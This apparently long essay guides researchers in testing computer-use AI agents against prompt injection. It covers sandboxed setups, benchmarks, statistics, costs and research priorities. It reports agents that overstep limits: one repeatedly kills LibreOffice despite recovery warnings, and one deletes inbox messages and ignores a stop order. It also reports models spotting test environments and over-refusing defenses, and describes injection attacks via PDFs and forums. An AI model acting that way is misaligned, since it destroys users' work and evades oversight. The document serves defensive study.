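A published attack success rate rarely covers the exact agent, settings and kind of task a user has in mind. Anyone with a reasonably powerful computer can get a closer estimate by running the agent on public test cases inside a simulated machine that holds no real data. It is best to use the cases exactly as released, because the results are easier to compare with earlier ones and nobody has to write a new attack.

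### Choosing one question

A small test can answer a narrow question, such as "With its default safeguards on, how often does this agent carry out the harmful step in these 65 cases, and how many of the users' tasks does it still finish?", but no test can settle whether an agent is safe in general. Before the first run, the tester should write down the question, the number of attempts, and the rule for counting a success, because it is tempting to choose the rule after seeing the results. If an attack works in one of three runs, that task's attack success rate is 33% if each run is counted separately and 100% if one success is enough.

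A test report needs to name more than the model. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) argues that a score describes a whole system: the model, the harness (the software that connects the model to the computer), the environment, and the user who gives the agent its authority. For example, in *MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026), the small open model Qwen 3.5 9B's average score fell from 20.2% to 7.0% when it had a command line as well as a mouse and keyboard.

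The benchmark's version matters too. Steel.dev's leaderboard, *osworld 2*, warns that the June and August releases of OSWorld 2.0 differ in both tasks and grading. OpenAI reported a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, while Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 79.5% for the same model on the offline part of OSWorld 2.1. The higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the agent improved, because the test changed.

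A useful record of a test includes the model's exact name, its reasoning setting, the safeguards, the available tools, the screenshot size, the step limit, the benchmark's release, any tasks left out, and the date.

### Two environments to start from

Desktop tests usually start from *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which has 369 tasks for real applications. Each task has a file that sets up the computer and a script that checks the result. The tasks involve no attacker, but RedTeamCUA, OS-Harm and the SA-CUA tests all build on OSWorld's software, so a tester who learns to run it can use much of the published security work.

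Eight of OSWorld's 369 tasks need a live Google Drive account, so a test that avoids live services has to leave them out. Xie and colleagues allow this, as long as testers report that they ran only the other 361. UK AISI's *OSWorld* is a version for Inspect, the British AI Security Institute's testing toolkit. It is easier to combine with other Inspect tests but supports only 246 tasks, so two people who report "an OSWorld score" may have run quite different sets.

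The original OSWorld tasks are short, taking a person a median of about two minutes, and XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on the corrected version, OSWorld-Verified. The 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 are much closer to office work. One is an expense claim in which the agent has to find the right amount among messy receipts, use an outdated reimbursement site, respond to an email that arrives partway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency. But Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls per task, so a single pass through the benchmark would take more than 34,000 calls, which is too many for most small studies.

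MyPCBench, which appeared in June 2026, simulates a computer that somebody has been using for years. The computer belongs to Michael Scott, the manager in the television comedy *The Office*. He is signed in to 17 imitation web services, including a bank, an airline and a mail provider, with 2,398 emails and 1,812 bank transactions. The records agree with one another, so a trip to Philadelphia appears in his bookings, his calendar and his bank account. Researchers can therefore give an agent the kind of access to private information that makes a signed-in assistant risky, without exposing a real person's data.

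The 184 tasks in MyPCBench are ordinary requests, such as sending a colleague $100 after checking that she is in the user's contacts. They include no attacks, so the benchmark is most useful for measuring how much a safeguard interferes with a signed-in agent's work. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, fully completed 55.4% of the tasks. A language model graded the runs from their screenshots and actions, which is less dependable than checking the state of the applications. Jang and colleagues ran each task only once per model, so they draw conclusions only from large differences.

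### A setup to copy

Seip and colleagues describe their tests of SA-CUA in enough detail for others to copy the setup. Each run used an Ubuntu virtual machine inside a container, a sealed package of software that is easy to delete and recreate. The machine had four processor cores, 4 GB of memory and a 32 GB disk. Its disk image was read-only, and the researchers recreated the container for every run, so any file the agent deleted was restored before the next run.

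The websites also ran in containers: GitLab, a Reddit-like forum, the file-storage service OwnCloud, and the chat service RocketChat, where a language model played the user's colleagues. Self-hosting makes a test repeatable, since live sites change their layout and block automated visitors. It is also safer. Liao and colleagues point out that the browser in OSWorld can reach the live web, where a misled agent could do real damage.

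A tester should therefore block the virtual machine's outside connections by default. The model can still control the machine, because the harness can run outside it, sending screenshots to the model and actions to the machine. Some released cases download real public software, such as a Python package. Testers can allow connections only to the archives those cases need or leave the cases out, and should report which option they chose.

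The SA-CUA tests used only invented passwords and private files. Fake mail and download servers inside the virtual machine recorded what the agent sent or fetched. If an agent sends an invented sales report to one of these servers, nobody is harmed and the server's log proves the leak.

The agent had at most 50 steps per run. At each step it received a screenshot and returned code for the mouse and keyboard, and the harness waited two seconds before taking the next screenshot. When the agent stopped, one program checked whether it had finished the user's task and another checked whether the attacker had succeeded. Both used the final state of the computer and the websites. In one GitLab case, the attack counted as successful if an impostor's account had become a member of the project.

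Checking the state avoids relying on the agent's own account of what it did, or on a language model's grading. Liao and colleagues rejected using a model to measure attack success because an injection can mislead the grader too. They used one only to judge whether an agent had attempted the attack, which the final state may not show.

Between runs, the researchers restored the databases and files and removed comments the agent had posted. Their checks counted only database entries created after the run began. Simultaneous runs used separate copies of each website. Without these precautions, an agent might get credit for something an earlier run had done.

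The SA-CUA tests also included 135 ordinary tasks with no attack. It makes sense to run tasks like these first, as Liao and colleagues did with their own, because attacking an agent that already fails at the user's task won't reveal much.

Even careful setups contain errors. Seip and colleagues had to fix one harmful action in the original RedTeamCUA cases because it disabled every later administrator command, so the user's task could fail for a reason unrelated to the agent's judgment. *OSWorld 2.0* describes a checking script that would accept a driving route when the user had asked for a walking route, because it checked only the stops. Scripts can also fail good work over a harmless difference in formatting. A tester should read some complete records of both passes and failures before trusting the totals.

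### What 65 tasks can show

Attacks on the unprotected agent succeeded in at least one of three runs on 30 of the 65 tasks adapted from RedTeamCUA, or 46.2%. For a rate p measured on n independent tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Here that is about 12 percentage points, so the true rate for similar tasks could plausibly be between 34% and 58%. Halving the margin would take four times as many tasks.

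Comparing two agents takes more cases than most people expect. Suppose the true rates are 40% and 30%, and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number of cases for each agent is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 353.

A slightly more exact formula gives 356, so 360 is a sensible target. With 65 independent cases per agent, the test could reliably detect a fall from 46% to about 23%, but not a much smaller one.

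Giving both agents the same cases can reduce the number of cases needed, because the comparison then depends only on those where their results differ. If only the first agent failed in 15% of cases and only the second failed in 5%, about 155 shared cases would be enough to detect the same ten-point difference.

Running each of 65 tasks three times gives 195 runs, but not necessarily 195 independent cases. If an attack's success depends entirely on a detail of the task, all three runs will end the same way, and the second and third will add nothing to the precision of the average success rate. When the outcomes of m runs of each task have a correlation of ρ, the average rate across n tasks is about as precise as one from nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent cases. Here, that is 195 cases if ρ is 0, about 98 if it is 0.5, and 65 if it is 1. Repeats also show how consistently an attack works, but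 they give the attacker more attempts, which can raise any rate that counts an attack as successful if it works at least once.

Different tasks can also overlap. The 864 cases in RedTeamCUA combine nine user tasks with 24 attacker goals, in four versions each. Forty of the swapped-value cases in the SA-CUA tests use the same forum thread and ask for the same text-editor plugin, so an agent that already knew the plugin's correct address might resist most of them for that reason alone. The 12-point margin is therefore too small for most existing benchmarks, and a tester should report results for each group of related cases as well as the total.

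### What it costs

195 runs of up to 50 steps each could take 9,750 steps. The two-second pauses alone would then total nearly five and a half hours, though several machines can run at once.

The main expense is usually the model. Seip and colleagues report that the unprotected agent used an average of 77,473 tokens in a successful run with GPT-5.6 Luna, or about 15.1 million tokens for 195 runs. The prices in the table come from OpenAI's November 2026 price list, *Flagship models*; a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Sol now costs over 20% less*; and Anthropic's page for Fable 5.2. The table assumes that 5% of the tokens are output, which costs more than input.

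| Model | Price per million tokens, input and output | 195 runs of average length | 195 runs that use all 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 and $1.20 | $4 | $34 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 and $10 | $36 | $330 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 and $40 | $145 | $1,300 |

The last column is a rough upper limit. It assumes that the average successful run took ten steps and that each request includes the current screenshot and up to ten earlier ones, so a 50-step run sends nine times as many screenshots as a ten-step run. Failed runs are often long, and a model that reasons at length produces more output, so the final bill will probably fall between the two columns. Reusing stored input can reduce the bill. OpenAI's discount for requests that can wait two hours or more is little use because the agent needs the result of each step before it can take the next.

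It is sensible to run five or ten tasks first, measure the tokens they use, and set a spending limit before starting the rest.

### Results that look safer than they are

An agent can appear safe because it is too weak to finish the attack. Liao and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on their 50 high-risk cases. Every attack succeeded when the agent started on the page with the injection, but only half did when it had to find the page itself. In 15 of the cases it never reached the page, and in another seven it tried to carry out the attack but failed. A tester can distinguish weakness from resistance by starting some runs at the injection and by counting attempts as well as successes.

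An agent can look safe because it refuses everything. CaMeL-CUA also looked safe, but it finished few of the users' tasks. To account for this, *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing groups of agents, runs ordinary tasks with and without each defense and reports the drop in task completion alongside the drop in attack success.

The agent may also recognize that it is being tested. Seip and colleagues found that models noticed web addresses that pointed to the local machine and correctly concluded that the sites were fake. The researchers then gave the sites realistic addresses that worked only inside the test. Other testers can do the same without changing the released cases. The researchers also removed a conspicuous opening phrase that models had learned to associate with prompt injections. Someone using the original cases should leave the phrase in and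 report that it may make the agent look more resistant than it is.

Attacks become less informative as they age. In the SA-CUA tests, attacks on an unprotected agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in 7.1% of the tasks adapted from WASP and 38.5% of those adapted from RedTeamCUA. Age explains only part of this difference, because an agent could finish the WASP tasks without acting on the injected text. Still, a tester who used only WASP would have thought the same agent much safer. OpenAI and Anthropic had the same problem when their models reached or approached the maximum score on older benchmarks.

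Including an older model that is known to be vulnerable is an inexpensive way to check the test setup. If the older model also resists every attack, the attacks may not be reaching the agent, or the checking script may be broken. If it fails often and the newer model doesn't, the newer model is better at resisting at least those attacks.

### Protecting other people

These tests should never involve live services. A hostile comment on a real forum could mislead a stranger's agent, even if the tester deletes it an hour later. Seip and colleagues posted nothing to live services, and Liao and colleagues used only invented files in a sealed environment.

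A tester should not use anyone else's account. Even if a colleague gives permission, their mailbox contains emails from people who never agreed to take part. The tester's own mailbox has the same problem. The model provider's terms are also worth reading before the test starts, since a long series of attack cases may look like misuse.

A study that uses only released cases will seldom uncover a new flaw, but it can. For example, the agent might send a file without showing the confirmation its developer promises. The tester should then stop, save the record and report the problem privately to the vendor, without trying variations to see how far the flaw extends. A useful report gives the product version, the settings, the released case and how many runs showed the problem. A careful report may not lead to a fix, as the University of Washington researchers found with Atlas. The tester can still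 publish the overall rates and the test settings, and hold back the details of the flaw until the vendor has had time to repair it.

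## Security questions that are cheap to study now

A question about these agents is cheap to study if the materials are already public, one or two people can answer it in weeks, nobody has to write a new attack, and either answer would change a decision. The decision might be whether to buy a product, turn on a setting or trust a published figure. This last condition rules out many studies, including tests of whether an attacker can fool a particular agent, because the answer is nearly always yes and a sensible user already plans for that.

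Eight questions meet the conditions, some more comfortably than others, and researchers have partly answered all of them.

### Do published results hold for current models?

Developers have replaced most of the models tested in published attack studies, so an obvious project is to run a released benchmark on a current model. The code is public for SA-CUA and for INFUSE, the command-line benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues. Two people could rerun either in two or three weeks. If a current model still fails old test cases, a buyer has good reason to restrict it or choose another.

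A good score is much less informative. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that early tests with static attacks have been saturated since mid-2025, and that attacks by human testers may be close to saturation too. The Google DeepMind team then built a more capable automated attacker that reliably got models to follow instructions in tool output, even models that had looked robust on public benchmarks.

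Some public test materials almost guarantee a good security score. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a competition that produced more than 8,000 successful attacks on 13 models. The organizers published their evaluation kit and 95 attacks that had worked on a Qwen model but on none of the closed models. Only government institutes received the full set, while each developer received the attacks on its own models and on open ones. Running the 95 public attacks on one of those closed models should therefore give a success rate near zero, regardless of the model's weaknesses.

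Results from one piece of software may not carry over to another. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded in their own test software and replayed them in two commercial products, Claude Code and Codex. Only 102 (22.4%) succeeded again. Some of that drop would probably have appeared in any rerun, because they had picked only attacks that worked the first time. A replication should also rerun the attacks in the original software, to separate the effect of this selection from the effect of changing software.

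The notes under a table can also change how its results should be interpreted. The lowest attack success rate in the INFUSE study, 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, came from runs that a spending cap had cut short, and the researchers warn against treating it as evidence of robustness. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) cites a comparison of 12 models on four agent-safety benchmarks that found low agreement between the benchmarks, so confirming a result on one provides little evidence about results on the others.

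### Is attack success concentrated in a few scenarios?

In Anthropic's July test of full computer use, all successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 came from a single scenario out of 14. Other studies show milder clustering. Seip and colleagues tested an unprotected agent on tasks adapted from RedTeamCUA. Attacks hidden in a shared PDF on a file-storage service succeeded in 76% of tasks with one model and 67% with another, compared with 13% to 38% on the forum and the chat service. Nguyen and colleagues found that a set of 20 attacks succeeded about half the time on four of 40 tasks. One of the four was a security task, so the agents weren't reliably more careful when the task was about security.

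The answer affects how a company should restrict its agent. If most failures involve shared documents, the company can keep the agent out of shared folders and lose little. If failures are spread evenly, no single restriction will prevent many of them, and the company has to limit the agent's accounts and powers more generally.

If a benchmark's developers share the result of each run, this study needs no new runs, and one person can do the analysis in a few days. Otherwise, the agent must attempt each scenario several times, because a single attempt per scenario can't distinguish an agent that always fails in half the scenarios from one that fails half the time in every scenario.

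A scenario may be unsafe even if no attack in it succeeded. Anthropic's stronger coding attacker broke every scenario that the original attacker had failed to break. A cluster of successful attacks may reflect the attacker's strengths as much as the agent's weaknesses.

### Do users notice what they approve?

Anthropic's experiment with paid testers suggests that most people miss a dangerous command in a programming tool. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies office work. Each of its 80 volunteers judged 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one example, the user says the agent may send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv, which it has built from the raw invoices. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary,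 so a short request would not show the user that sending the file breaks the restriction.

The volunteers saw one of four displays.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
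| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Rearranging the same facts may also have helped, but the adjusted estimate ranged from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best display, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether people block more overreach when they set rules in advance. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked. The block rate for those seven actions was 20.1 percentage points lower among participants who wrote rules than among those who approved each action separately.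 The rule-writers chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves. They personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under their rules.

Both studies dealt with agents that call tools, where a request can name a file and a recipient. A useful follow-up would cover agents that operate a computer through its screen. It could show people mock approval requests for an expense claim, some with a wrong amount or bank account, and vary what each request displays. This would require no agent or attack. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports interviews and a survey of software practitioners about permission decisions, and its public study materials could be a starting point. Testing about 100 people would probably take four to six weeks, mostly for recruitment and any ethics review.

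If employees miss a wrong account number, their employer should stop relying on final approval as a safeguard and give the agent an account that can only save drafts. If they catch the error when the number on file appears beside it, the employer should require that display.

A laboratory study probably makes people look more careful than they are. Half of Hossain and colleagues' requests were unsafe, whereas an employee might see hundreds of safe requests before an unsafe one. A study that counts only the planted errors people catch would also miss some drawbacks of supervision. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that human oversight helped avoid manipulative screen designs, but it also narrowed people's attention and added to their mental load. Other users never see the requests because approval is automatic. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links user review to 105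 of 290 incident reports, and 80 of those 105 involved automatic approval.

### What do products permit and record by default?

A vendor's help pages describe what an agent will ask the user about and what its history will show, and checking those descriptions against the product takes more patience than expertise. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control. An audit could use their classification for its headings. It could also follow the method of Roesner and Kohlbrenner's study of seven browser products by building harmless pages and recording what each agent does with them.

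Logging is a good place to begin. To support the claim that a product logs every external action, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) calls for checking the agent's log and an independent record against each other. A tester could set up a small website with invented data and have the agent do 20 harmless things there, such as saving a draft or renaming a file. The website's log would show any action missing from the agent's log and any entry in the agent's log that matches no action. The comparison can't detect an action missing from both logs.

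Auditing five products this way might take two or three weeks and cost little more than the subscriptions. Even a short check can reveal a mismatch. Simon Willison found one when he briefly tried Atlas on a bank's website.

An employer could use the results immediately. Given the unclear records that Jones and colleagues describe, the agent's own history may be the only evidence of who did what. The employer can rely on that history in a dispute if it is complete, and otherwise can keep separate records or give the agent its own account.

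An audit describes only one version of a product, on one subscription plan, on one date. The vendor may also keep records that users can't see, so an action missing from the visible history may still have been logged. More logging isn't always better. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a complete log can contain personal data and the agent's reasoning, which gives attackers a reason to steal it.

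### How much ordinary work does each defense prevent?

Anthropic reported how many attacks got past auto mode in its browser tests, but not how many ordinary tasks auto mode prevented. Anyone who can use the product could estimate this by running the same tasks with auto mode on and off. The study needs no attacks, and the tasks in MyPCBench would suit it well. The study might take two or three weeks and a few hundred dollars in model fees.

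A defense's effect on task completion can vary a great deal between models. When Nguyen and colleagues strengthened the agent's written instructions, task completion rose by 42.4 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and fell by 16.9 points for Gemma 3 12B. These changes come from runs that contained attacks, so part of the gain may mean that fewer attacks derailed the task. The study's 720 attack-free runs match the number needed for 18 models to do 40 tasks once each with no defense, so they don't show how the defenses affect task completion when there is no attack, which is the usual situation.

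Some benchmarks are too small to show whether a defense makes an agent worse at ordinary tasks. WASP has 37 such tasks, according to *Heads of Security* (2026). If an agent completes 80% of them, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so the drop in performance from a defense that blocks one task in ten could easily go unnoticed.

A lower completion rate can also be a sign that a defense is working. *OSWORLD 2.0* describes an agent that responded to an unexpected prompt by repeatedly shutting down LibreOffice and ignoring the document recovery warnings so it could continue. A defense that stopped this would lower the completion rate and might save the user's work. Testers should therefore count safe and unsafe completions separately. They should also keep a separate count of runs in which the agent stopped to ask a reasonable question, since a real user might answer in seconds.

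A company can require a defense for everyone if it interferes very little with honest work. But if the defense blocks a lot of that work, employees will look for ways to turn it off, and the company might do better to limit what the agent can access.

### Which parts of common screens can outsiders write to?

Seip and colleagues have already done much of the groundwork by labeling 160 screens to test SA-CUA. The screens contain 20,744 visible elements, such as buttons, links and paragraphs. Someone other than the site's operator could change what 8,515 (41%) of these elements showed.

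The shares below come from their counts for individual sites and applications.

| Site or application | Screens | Elements | Share that outsiders can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibreOffice | 7 | 3,991 | 72% |
| Thunderbird | 8 | 906 | 50% |
| GitHub | 8 | 1,085 | 50% |
| Stack Overflow | 13 | 1,869 | 42% |
| English Wikipedia | 8 | 2,245 | 37% |
| Amazon | 6 | 730 | 30% |
| Booking.com | 16 | 1,732 | 27% |
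| The New York Times | 11 | 562 | 5% |
| Python documentation | 2 | 215 | 0% |

The 41% figure depends heavily on which screens the researchers chose. Seven LibreOffice screens contain a third of all the elements that outsiders could change, and without them the overall share falls to 34%. The web captures also include 23 repeats of the same pages with a cookie banner showing, so the figures for individual sites are more useful than the total.

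The dataset has no expense system, so an employer could label screens from its own. The dataset's screens averaged about 130 elements. At ten seconds an element, one person could label 20 screens of that size in a little over seven hours. A second person should independently label some of the same screens, because some elements are hard to judge.

The result would show which pages an agent can read with little risk and which need masking or a separate account. If outsiders can write to only one column of the expense system, hiding that column may be enough. If they can write almost anywhere, it is safer to give the agent a folder of receipts that someone has already checked.

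Counting elements doesn't measure how prominent or persuasive they are. About 24% of the changeable elements held only a short value, such as a price or a date. These are too short to hold an instruction, but a false price can inflate an expense claim.

### Do automatic graders agree with people about harm?

Many studies use a language model to decide whether a run ended in harm, because reading thousands of records by hand takes too long. Nguyen and colleagues checked their graders against people, who supplied 624 labels for 219 items. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

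κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It is more informative than percentage agreement when harm is rare. If 10% of runs are harmful, a grader that labels every run harmless matches the human labels 90% of the time but has a kappa of 0.

The single model that judged attacks for the study's main results had a kappa of 0.53 against the human consensus, while a committee of three models from different companies reached 0.92. The single model tended to miss successful attacks, so the reported average attack success rate of 19.6% may be too low. A separate set of fixed checks, which looked for evidence such as changed credentials, gave a lower average of 15.4%, but the two methods' results differed in both directions. For GPT-5.4, the fixed checks found successful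 attacks in 19.6% of runs and the single judging model found them in 12.6%.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* reports that four of the five benchmarks it reviewed rely mainly on yes-or-no tests of the final state or the calls an agent made. It argues that graders should look at the whole run, since an agent can depart from the user's wishes in ways these tests don't cover.

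The grader's instructions can also affect the measured harm rate. For pairs of models, Ding and colleagues told their grader to lean toward "unsafe" if the planner had assigned a harmful step, even if the model operating the screen had failed to carry it out. A check of the final state might have counted some of these runs as safe. The instruction could therefore account for part of the higher harm rate they found for pairs, although their other experiments support their explanation that splitting a task hides its purpose.

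Two people could label 200 run records in about two weeks, allowing five minutes for each. The sample should include plenty of harmful runs, and the labelers should not see the grader's verdicts. If their labels match the verdicts closely, other researchers can use the grader with more confidence. If not, readers should discount the rates it produced, and the next study should use a committee of graders or add fixed checks. High agreement can still mislead when the labelers and the grader miss the same errors. For example, neither can catch a wrong account number if the record doesn't include the right one.

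### Does a more specific request make the agent safer?

OpenAI advises users to avoid broad requests, and it seems reasonable that clear instructions would make an agent harder to divert. Seip and colleagues tested this with three kinds of request. A generic request told the agent to install whatever package a forum thread discussed, a loose one described what the package should do, and a specific one gave the package's name and the procedure. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent.

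| Model | Generic | Loose | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, at least one success in three runs | 50.0% | 46.2% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, one run | 42.9% | 38.5% | 36.0% |

The rates fall in the expected order for both models, but there were very few tasks. The percentages imply 14 generic, 26 loose and 25 specific tasks. One more or one fewer success on the generic tasks would change that rate by seven percentage points, more than the difference between generic and specific requests for Qwen. The groups also contained different mixes of attacks.

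A study would need about 1,080 independent cases for each wording to reliably detect a fall from 50% to 44%, but only about 90 to detect a fall from 50% to 30%. A small study could therefore detect a large effect from specific wording, but not a small one. Writing every task in all three ways, with the same attack, would make better use of the cases. This might take three or four weeks.

Specific wording may also help prevent accidents by keeping an important fact in front of the agent. In *SEAM* (2026), agents had to notice that a booking was dangerous for the person, such as an MRI scan for someone with a pacemaker. When asked just before confirming, they said to stop in 29% to 45% of harmful tasks if the fact about the person was on the record in front of them, but in only 2% to 14% if they had read it in an email several screens earlier. Putting the fact in the request might help, but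 agents that noticed the danger often confirmed the booking anyway.

*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) argues that writing a complete instruction isn't feasible because it would have to list every constraint and expectation. Agents may also ignore clear instructions. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox and didn't stop when told to.

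A test of this question can also succeed too easily. If the user's request already contains the package name and the procedure, the agent barely needs the forum thread, and it is safer because the user has done part of its job.

### How the list compares with larger agendas

*Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, June 2025) is a roadmap by researchers from Palo Alto Networks, RAND and Schmidt Sciences, based on an expert workshop. It divides the work into three parts: protecting agents from attack, protecting what users entrust to them, and protecting everyone else from malicious agents. The projects it proposes within these parts, which the workshop did not rank, include a standard list of an agent's components, ways to recover an agent after an attack, and decoy systems that attract malicious agents.

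The product audit fits this roadmap best. Nichols and colleagues want agents to give users understandable and reliable records of their activity, and they warn that logs an agent writes itself may not match what it did. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) later recommended that developers log an agent's inputs, actions and outcomes, and let users inspect what the agent did for them. In the United States, NIST's cybersecurity center has asked for logs that agents can't tamper with, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. A small audit can show how far current products are from having such logs.

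In their roadmap, Nichols and colleagues ask most emphatically for a shared, realistic test environment, which would make the studies of old benchmarks, defenses and graders easier to compare. It is expensive to build because they want it to represent company networks and even the control systems of power grids, for which realistic models are hard to obtain. None of the eight questions covers their work on malicious agents.

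Funders may also want a different kind of researcher. *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, a personal view by Abbey Chaver, who works at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, lists priorities such as protecting AI models from theft and tampering, and verifying how people use computing power. Chaver concludes that the main shortage is of people with experience in fields such as security engineering, AI infrastructure and standards. A student with a month to spare can't fill that gap but could label screens or audit a product.

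Three other priorities are harder to study, for different reasons. Large adaptive tests, like the one at Google DeepMind, are meant to find new attacks, which takes a strong automated attacker and a lot of computing. Testing attacks on live products puts other people's accounts at risk, so it needs the vendor's cooperation. Measuring how often agents harm people requires a count of incidents and a count of tasks, and vendors hold most of the data on tasks. The 290 incident reports show how things go wrong, but nobody can calculate a rate from them without knowing how many tasks went well.

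### Do cheap studies go out of date too quickly?

These studies could be out of date by the time people read them. Zhu and Cai observe that models, instructions, computing budgets and benchmarks change too quickly for researchers to pool many headline scores. Nichols and colleagues similarly observe that knowledge of how to attack agents changes quickly. Claude 3 Haiku was retired during Nguyen and colleagues' study, before they could measure its performance without attacks.

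Cheap studies also tend to measure whatever is easy to count. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) finds that prompt injection benchmarks overwhelmingly score individual actions. Counting clicks on a planted link is much easier than measuring whether an agent respected what its user wanted. *Safety, or Just Capability?* cites a review of 210 safety benchmarks that found repeated gaps between the behavior measured and the risks the benchmarks were presented as addressing. Several small studies could give a buyer precise figures that don't measure the relevant risks.

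The objection applies more strongly to one-off scores than to measurements that others can repeat. If a tester publishes the tasks, settings and scoring rules, someone else can run them on the next model and see what changed. An audit also records what a product did on a given date, which is useful when a vendor changes a default or a customer disputes an old transaction. People change more slowly than software, so a finding that users overlook account numbers when an agent asks for approval will probably still hold after that agent is replaced.

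However, rerunning a static benchmark on every new model doesn't make it a better measure. The measured rate of successful attacks will trend reassuringly downward even if better attackers are succeeding more often. This is a reason to prefer questions about products, people and screens over questions about old attacks.

### Which to study first

The ranking below gives the most weight to whether an answer would change a decision, then to how long the answer would stay useful, and the least to cost, since all eight questions are affordable to study.

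| Rank | Question | What would make the answer out of date | Reason for the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What do products permit and record by default? | A product update | Users can act on the answer at once, and it needs no attack |
| 2 | How much ordinary work does each defense prevent? | A new model or defense | Buyers need this figure beside every attack success rate |
| 3 | Do users notice what they approve? | A redesigned approval request | Many products depend on approval, but good partial answers exist |
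| 4 | Do automatic graders agree with people about harm? | A new grader | The answer affects how far to trust many other studies |
| 5 | Which parts of common screens can outsiders write to? | A redesigned site | It is cheap and lasting, but useful only to someone who can restrict what the agent sees |
| 6 | Is attack success concentrated in a few scenarios? | A stronger attacker | It can guide limits, but an apparently safe scenario may not stay safe |
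| 7 | Do published results hold for current models? | A new model or attack | Only a bad result is informative |
| 8 | Does a more specific request make the agent safer? | A new model | The effect looks small, and users should be specific anyway |

The audit comes first because every other test depends on knowing which safeguards were on. But a company that has already chosen a product and knows its settings would learn more from measuring the drawbacks of a defense, so the order of the top two is debatable.

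Rerunning an old benchmark ranks low, though it is probably the most common project for a newcomer. It is a good way to learn the tools, and the result is worth reporting if a current model is still vulnerable to old attacks.

Specific wording comes last because it barely meets the fourth condition. In Seip and colleagues' tests, the unprotected agent using Qwen completed 83.3% of tasks with generic requests and 100% of tasks with specific ones. Users therefore have a good reason to be specific whether or not doing so protects them from attack.
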